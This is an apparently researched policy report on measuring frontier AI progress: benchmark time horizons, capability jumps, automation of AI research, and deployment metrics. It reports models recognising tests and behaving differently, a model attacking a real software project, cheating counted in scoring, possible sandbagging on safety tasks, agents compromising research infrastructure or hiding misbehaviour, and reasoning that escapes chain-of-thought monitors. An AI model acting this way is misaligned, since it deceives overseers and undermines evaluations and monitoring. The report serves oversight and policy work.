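In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). Horizons would grow about 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one. The models had not changed, so analysts who switch to a new suite need to run the old models on it too before they announce an acceleration.

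*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

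AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and three months later it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revised estimate did not depend on one unusual result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

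### Why scores mislead

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest standard tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five. AISI could calculate time horizons for both models only because it limited them to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, their success rates are too high for the calculation. METR had a similar problem with its suite in May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

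The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can reach the maximum score on a test. It measures how efficiently a model works out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The foundation verified that result on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score would therefore give the wrong ranking for the standard setup.

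A fixed test setup lets analysts compare models over time, which is why AISI keeps its token limit even though the limit understates what models can do. A setup adapted to each model comes closer to showing what a determined user could get out of it. METR leans towards adapting, and uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold that suits each model before it runs the main test. For a shared picture, the fixed score is better for spotting changes in the trend, and the adapted score is better for judging the danger of a particular model.

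Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to the technology news site eWEEK (2026). The second figure is far outside the range METR's test can measure. An entry that gave either number without the scoring rule would be nearly useless.

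Models may also have seen a test's answers during training. Details of old software flaws are widely available online and so end up in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of ExploitBench from flaws found between June and August 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, treat this as a permanent problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They write that models often approach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. On ARC-AGI-3, this took eight months. The researchers recommend tests that change monthly and question sets that evaluators keep under strict access controls.

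High scores on tests that a computer can mark don't carry over fully to ordinary work. In its November update, METR included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

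In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' benchmark scores into time horizons at 80% reliability and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on a conversion between two scales, and Naam discusses the objections that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Even so, a gap this large suggests that officials shouldn't read a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. Benchmark scores are probably a better guide to cyberattacks than to office work, though, because a cyberattack has a clear test of success.

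### Models that recognise a test

Testers need a model to behave as it would in real use, but models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well be better at this.

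Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, misbehaviour rose in some cases. This experiment is better evidence of how recognising a test affects behaviour than a count of remarks, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

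In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. The same doubt applies to the gap between Sol's 48% and Astra's 0% on OpenAI's test, unless OpenAI can show that Astra thought the task was real.

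A model's recognition that it is being tested affects ability tests less than behaviour tests, because a model that tries its best will get the same score either way. Recognition becomes a problem for ability tests if the model has a reason to do badly, for instance because a high score would delay its release. For behaviour tests, an entry could record how often the model mentioned testing and whether evaluators tried to suppress this recognition.

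### How to measure a jump

A capability jump is a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted. To identify one, analysts have to forecast a score before they see it, and they need to know how much earlier scores differed from such forecasts. Time horizons grow by repeated doubling, so gains in them are easiest to count in doublings.

Suppose a measure has doubled every four months and a developer releases a model six months after the previous leader.

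1. Six months is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 doublings, so the forecast is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times the old score.
2. The new model scores 8 times the old score, which is three doublings.
3. The score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 doublings above the forecast. At four months per doubling, the model has arrived six months early.
4. If past scores have typically strayed from the trend by half a doubling, the deviation is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 standard deviations.

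If the scatter followed a bell curve, a score that far above the trend would happen by chance about once in 700 models. In practice it would happen more often, because analysts estimate the scatter from a few dozen models at most. Tracking many measures would also produce more chance deviations.

The result depends heavily on the trend that analysts assume, so a revision like AISI's changes the size of any jump:

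| Assumed doubling time | Expected gain in six months | Doublings above forecast | Months early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.5 | 6 |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 | 18 |

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, describes a real case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. A forecast that assumed time horizons double every four months would have put Opus 4.6 at 7.7 hours. The measured 12 hours is 0.6 of a doubling higher, or about two and a half months early. By the half-doubling rule, that is only 1.3 standard deviations, well short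 of an alarm.

But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could have been below the forecast or more than eight times as high. The tests are least precise for the models most likely to make a dangerous jump, because those models can complete nearly all of the tasks. Measurement error alone can then be larger than half a doubling, and the three-deviation rule would miss all but very large jumps.

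A bigger surprise came from tests of what models can work out without writing down their reasoning. This ability matters because safety monitors often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. Using data up to April 2026, the Think Fast researchers had predicted that the 50% time horizon for unwritten reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, and AISI's own estimate, for mathematics alone, is 30 minutes. So Astra reached a level the researchers had expected several years later. The exact figure is uncertain, because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 tests in the Think Fast suite and the curve used to estimate the time horizon no longer fits well. But the gap between 7 and 30 minutes is about two doublings, and two groups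 using different tests got similar answers.

### One-off jumps and lasting acceleration

After a jump, officials also need to know whether progress has returned to its old pace. In the worked example, the new model gained three doublings in six months, or one every two months. If that pace continues, scores will be 64 times higher after another year. If the jump was a one-off and the old trend resumes, they will be 8 times higher. The two forecasts differ by only one doubling after four months and 1.5 after six, so with the usual scatter in scores it could take about half a year to tell them apart. AISI faced this problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it declined to say whether the results were a break from the trend or the start of a new trend.

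There is a similar argument about Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR argued against a single jump as the whole explanation, and a forum user, dprkay (2026), agreed in *dprkay's Shortform*. But dprkay redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. The chart includes so few models that the trend depends a good deal on how the analyst chooses to draw it.

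### Are the jumps real?

Some researchers think that apparent jumps often come from how performance is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known version of this argument, and AISI's 32-step attack can illustrate it. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each step and must complete all 32. At 90% per step it completes the attack about 3% of the time, at 95% about 19% and at 98% about 52%, so steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden jump in completed attacks.

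Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like degrees Celsius, where each step means the same amount. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so a chart of scores can't show the size of a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed this range long ago, but it still affects the historical trend analysts use in their forecasts.

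Others find the evidence of real acceleration convincing because separate measurements agree. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, but all three rely on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models heavily. Progress may not have sped up elsewhere. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error largely cancels out when analysts compare models on the same test, so deviations from a trend are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves.

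The agreement is weaker for individual models. Mythos Preview scored far above AISI's cyber trend, yet adding it to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. The model may have improved much more at hacking than at software tasks in general, or METR's suite may have too few tasks hard enough to measure the gain.

If capabilities really do jump suddenly, forecasts will give little warning. Governments would then need tests on checkpoints while a model is still in training, and responses prepared in advance. If the jumps mostly result from how tests are scored, officials could instead ask for finer measures that rise gradually, and the shared picture should keep results for each task so that analysts can recalculate scores with other methods. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators at once and tying reassessment to concrete events,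 such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own.

A jump in completed attacks matters to defenders even if the underlying progress is smooth, because an intruder who fails at step 30 of 32 may do little damage, while one who finishes can take over the network. AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of full successes. An official who saw only full successes could have seen almost none until models began completing the attack, though the average step count would have been rising for months.

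## How much AI research is done by AI systems?

Test scores show officials what a model can do, but not whether its developer is using it to build the next one. AI research automation, the use of AI systems for AI research and development, is already well under way. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. For every day that a member of OpenAI's research staff works, AI agents run for about three eight-hour days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Outsiders know much less about how much this speeds up research, and most of what they know comes from the companies' own posts.

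### Why it could matter more than any test score

If AI systems speed up AI research, every other figure in the shared picture goes out of date sooner. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so an official who relies on a three-month-old measurement underestimates the best model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.8. If progress were twice as fast, the factor would be 3.2.

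Human review could also fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously. Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. It still expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

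In July 2026, more than 1,200 people inside the companies asked the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

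### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some show how far automation has gone, some how fast AI is progressing, and some whether people can still oversee the work. Several fit more than one group, so the table lists each under its main one, with the researchers' ratings.

| Group | Metric | Ease of collection | Commercial or security sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extent | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
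| Extent | People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Extent | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Extent | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Extent | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Extent | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
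| Extent | Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Extent | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Pace | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Share of staged sabotage that safeguards catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
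| Oversight | AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Oversight | Lists of what AI agents may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Most measures of how much AI research is automated record automation that has already happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but they are a poor guide to how much a model helps in a real laboratory. Time-tracking software would sort researchers' on-screen activity into categories, and a shift from writing code to instructing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation. Headcount is harder to interpret, since a company might need fewer researchers as agents take over tasks, or might hire more because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable.

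The pace metric tracks how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same score. The reduction could come from AI systems doing research, better data or larger experiments, so a government would have to read this metric alongside the extent metrics.

To measure sabotage, staff tell a model to insert a backdoor or falsify a result in a copy of the company's systems, and count how often the safeguards catch it. To measure defects, they sample AI-produced work and record what was wrong with it, whether a person had reviewed it and when someone found the problem. The permission lists cover actions such as changing production code or starting a training run, but a company's written rules may be stricter than its practice.

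### Four metrics for confidential reports

The researchers single out four metrics as promising candidates for confidential reports to governments.

To measure **AI use in high-stakes decisions**, a company would survey the people who decide to launch a training run, divide compute between teams or release a model. They would record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged or pointed out a risk that changed the outcome. They would also rate how important AI was and describe how they checked its work. A company could add these questions to its existing approval process, but would first have to define which decisions count. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning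 was still a minimal fraction. It says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. However, the amount of text is a weak measure of influence, because one sentence of advice can redirect an expensive project.

An **AI subversion incident** is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research process, such as by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. The company would record the model and task, how staff detected the attempt, how serious it was and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure would probably qualify. Companies would need costly monitoring systems to collect this information, and a low count could mean well-behaved models or poor detection. Governments would want the results of the sabotage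 tests as well, to judge how much the monitors miss. The count would also rise as agents worked more hours, even if they misbehaved at the same rate, so governments would want incidents per thousand agent-hours.

The **distribution of compute** overlaps with the compute allocation disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose, but Chan and colleagues mainly look for growth in internal inference, which means running models for the developer's own staff. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Developers already track compute closely to manage costs, so most of the extra work would be sorting jobs into categories. Companies may sort them differently, and efficiency gains can reduce the compute a category uses without any change in the work done.

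A partial compute figure can mislead. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These numbers imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of this compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. A government tracking compute for only the most capable model would have seen a sharp slowdown.

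**Capital share** is the easiest of the four to collect, because companies already track R&D spending for budgets and tax:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to compute, but compute's share of spending can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so compute is 75% of the total. If it doubles its compute spending to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86% with no extra automation. If chip prices rise by half instead, the share rises to 82%. Data on how the developer divides its compute among uses would help officials tell these cases apart, because automation should increase internal inference and a bigger training run would not.

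### What the developers have reported

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

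In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure depends heavily on what counts as leading. It appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes measuring how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check the numbers.

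OpenAI has focused on how its staff use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had grown a lot. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company is aiming for a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. At Google, AI generated half of new code by early 2026, according to Chan and colleagues.

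Officials can't rank the three companies with these figures, because shares of code, agent hours and "led" research measure different things. A high share of AI-written code can also go with a modest gain in speed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that a 90% share probably makes engineers less than twice as productive. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, explains that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises the share much more than the useful output.

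If AI instantly does a share s of the work, measured by the time people would have spent on it, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI takes over 80% of that. Then s is 0.32 and research goes about 1.5 times as fast, assuming nobody spends time checking the AI's work. The speed-up is tenfold when s is 0.9 and a hundredfold when s is 0.99, so near full automation a small change in the reported share could mean a very large change in speed. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck, such as choosing research directions, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. The formula ignores the compute that experiments need, which would probably limit the gains long before they reached a hundredfold.

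Anthropic's evidence on the research judgement bottleneck is mixed. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a coding session and showed models the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the sample included only wrong turns, the result shows that models are improving but not that they have better research judgement than people.

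There are few independent checks. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey offered little evidence about the risk. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), found that data across the field depend on patchy voluntary releases and that existing legal requirements aren't aimed at research automation.

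Researchers still disagree about whether automation is speeding up AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that progress sped up with its Mythos models. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent general speedup, though Epoch AI has found acceleration on some programming and mathematics measures. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

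### Safety research and capabilities research

Even an accurate figure for total automation could hide a worrying difference between types of research. Suppose a developer gives a model equal numbers of equally difficult capabilities and safety tasks, and the model completes 50% of the capabilities tasks but only 30% of the safety tasks. A government that received only the 40% average would not see this gap. The model might also be secretly holding back on the safety tasks, and a count of subversion incidents would miss this unless the company's monitors caught it.

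Chan and colleagues advise companies to compare AI's performance on safety and capabilities research, and to ask safety teams and model-building teams separately how much AI helps them. If automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, AI systems could gain dangerous abilities before safeguards against them are ready.

AI can do safety research very well when the goal is easy to score. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and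 the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Much safety work has no such score, and a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer than it is. Safety research may therefore speed up less than capabilities research, even when models put the same effort into both.

### Proposals to require reporting

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers file confidential reports on AI research automation with the US government every quarter and whenever something material changes. The reports are meant to keep officials from missing important advances between reviews. Accredited private verifiers would check, under government supervision, that developers followed the wider framework. In October the group put forward a framework that would require firms to disclose how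 they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

IFP puts more weight on public information. It recommends that companies and industry bodies publish information on trends and risks in research automation, and that Congress pass laws on how companies manage those risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year and to advise senior officials directly. IFP would have the government set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

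Public figures would let outside researchers check a company's claims and compare them with test results. Confidential reports could include sensitive metrics that companies are unlikely to publish in detail, such as the distribution of compute. The two can be combined, and Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some of the confidential data as industry-wide totals.

The reporting burden varies a great deal between metrics, though critics can reasonably object to it. Calculating capital share would take an accountant a few days, while monitoring every agent for subversion requires new systems that use a lot of compute. Developers arguably need that monitoring anyway to run thousands of agents safely. A first round of reports could cover spending, compute and permission lists.

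Vague definitions are a harder problem. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including infrastructure staff and managers, which changes its ratio of agent time to human time. Companies' danger thresholds also differ. Anthropic's policy refers to fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, while OpenAI's "High" level is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A rule about "material changes" would also be vague unless it gave numbers, such as a doubling of agent hours per researcher. Epoch AI has published a classification that divides AI research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has already used it to sort its agents' output, so a government could ask other developers to do the same.

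Companies could also game the figures. They might understate automation to avoid government intervention, for example by recording an agent's work under the name of the engineer who approved it. In public, they may want to overstate it, since a high figure helps sell coding agents and attract investors. They could also raise the share of AI-written code, without much gain in research, by encouraging staff to use AI as much as possible. Officials could compare a company's confidential reports with what it tells customers and investors, and ask it to explain any large difference.

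## How widely are models deployed, inside and outside their developers?

OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google reports more than a billion monthly users of its Gemini app. Companies publish such figures readily, but a government can learn little about risk from them. It would learn more from knowing how many AI agents are running, what those agents may do without human approval, and which unreleased models a developer's staff already use. Companies publish little of this information, and nobody has it for open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

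### Five measures of deployment

| Measure | What it counts | Decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | People or accounts active in a week or month | Withdrawing a model |
| Tokens processed | Text that models read and write | Chip export controls |
| Agents and running time | Agents at work, times the hours they run | Warning defenders, pausing work inside a company |
| Permissions | Actions agents may take without a person's approval | Releasing a model, pausing work inside a company |
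| Presence in critical infrastructure and government | Power, water, hospital and agency systems that depend on a model | Withdrawing a model, warning defenders |

User counts don't measure how heavily models are used. A student who asks ChatGPT to check an essay counts as one user, as does an intruder who runs 1,000 agents day and night. In a week, the intruder's agents work 168,000 hours, as much as 168,000 people who each use an agent for an hour. Permissions also matter, because an agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve can do little harm on its own, but one with authority to send them could empty an account before anyone noticed.

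User counts are more useful for harms that can affect any ordinary user. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a safety research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health. If an update led ChatGPT to reinforce harmful beliefs in one user in a million, it would affect about 1,200 people a week. Officials can also use these counts to estimate how many people would lose a service if they ordered it withdrawn, as they did with Fable 5.

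### What the companies publish

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and more than 1 billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These totals may be too high because one person with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can be counted more than once, a problem that OpenAI acknowledges in its own study and that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* discusses. Officials also can't directly compare OpenAI's figures with Google's, because Google reports monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones.

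Google's models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That was 40% more than three months earlier, a pace at which traffic would nearly quadruple in a year. The number of Gemini app users had grown by only about half over the previous year. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, argues that a significant portion of the token growth comes from Google sending its own search and office-software queries through Gemini. Tokens are also a rough guide to compute, because a large model needs far more compute per token than a small one. A government deciding on chip exports would want the total split by model and by type of customer.

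There is less data on agents. In September OpenAI reported more than 35 million weekly users across ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, and 2.5 million companies using its products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The 35 million figure equals about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly user count, and it doesn't measure how many agents each person runs or for how long. The clearest available figure for running time is still the one OpenAI gives for its own research staff.

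No comparable public totals exist for agents' permissions or for the use of models in critical infrastructure. The customer who installs an agent usually decides what it may access, so even the developer may not know. Bengio and colleagues' companion report on agents recommends "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task needs) and a traceable identity for each agent. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that US federal agencies give each agent an identifier linked to its permissions, log what it does and revoke the identifier if something goes wrong. A central office could then add up agents and permissions across government from these records. Rosen and Covino also want CAISI to write logging standards for agents in high-stakes settings, including critical infrastructure. Without such records, an official who wanted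 to withdraw a model would have to ask hospitals and power companies individually whether they depended on it.

### Models that only the developer's staff can use

Rosen and Covino warn that internal deployment may carry outsized risks of sabotage, misuse and loss of control, because internal models are often stronger than any the public can use. Internal agents work close to the company's code, its training systems and the parameters of its next model. Theft is also a danger, because they judge that most frontier companies could not keep out highly capable state or criminal hackers. A thief who copied an internal model would have a stronger model than any on the market, without the safeguards of a public version.

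Developers don't routinely publish how long their staff use a model before its release, but outsiders can sometimes work out a minimum. Anthropic polled its research staff about their work with Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the public first got Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic's staff therefore had at least ten weeks with a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release. At the recent pace of progress, a ten-week lead gives staff a model with a time horizon about 1.6 times as long as the public's.

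Most existing arrangements start from a planned release. The 30-day period in the June 2026 order is counted back from the first release to trusted partners. If a developer's staff had already used a model for ten weeks by then, the government would have missed almost the first six weeks. A developer that never planned a release would have no date to count from. CAISI's testing agreements seem to have the same limit. Rosen and Covino infer from the agreements' focus on "pre-deployment" evaluation that they cover only models meant for the public, and they urge CAISI to negotiate access to internal models as well.

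California's SB 53 covers more. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state gets the company's own conclusions, and may get them only after staff have used a model for a whole quarter.

The EU's AI Act applies mainly once a developer puts a model on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer's coding agents might not qualify for this exemption, since they help build the products it sells. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of very large models. These notices could reveal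 that a model exists, but not how staff use it.

A government would need an entry for each internal model from the day that staff or agents first use it for real work. The entry would include the checkpoint's name, the evaluations the company ran beforehand, the weekly agent-hours, the number of staff with access, and the permission list that Chan and colleagues propose. It would also show how much of the agents' activity the company monitors and which of the public version's safeguards are missing. Officials could compare these entries over time. For example, if agents gained permission to start training runs, the risk would have grown even if agent-hours stayed flat.

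Developers could object that they produce new checkpoints all the time, and that reporting each one would overwhelm both them and governments. A threshold would help, such as reporting a checkpoint only when it scores clearly above every released model, or when agents running on it gain permission to change live systems. Developers can also argue that it is best to discover a model's faults inside the company, since switching off a model for a few thousand staff is easier than withdrawing it from millions of customers. That argument doesn't address the risk of theft, and it depends on the company noticing the faults. Officials can't judge whether it would unless they know how much activity it monitors.

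### Open-weight models leave no central record

Developers of closed models run them on their own or rented servers, so they hold a record of every request. Developers of open-weight models have no such record once someone has downloaded the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and that many misuse incidents involve them. If that gap holds, open-weight models will match Fable 5, which officials withdrew in June 2026, between September 2026 and June 2027. Anyone could then use a model that capable without an account, a misuse filter or a log.

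The growth of agents widens the gap in the records. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and its derivatives have become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. If such an agent uses an open-weight model, it can work for weeks on a private computer without appearing in any company's statistics.

Governments have three partial substitutes. The easiest to get is **download counts**, which Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, publishes for each model. But one download can supply a thousand machines or go unused. Automated software tests can download the same model hundreds of times, while copies passed between users or posted on other sites aren't counted. Download counts can show which models are popular, and perhaps when interest in one suddenly rises.

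Hosting providers, the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, could report how many tokens they process for each model. These figures would measure use much more directly than downloads do. They would miss people who run models on their own hardware and people who rent chips and install the model themselves, since the cloud company can then see how heavily the chips are used but not what they run. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would probably choose one of these routes.

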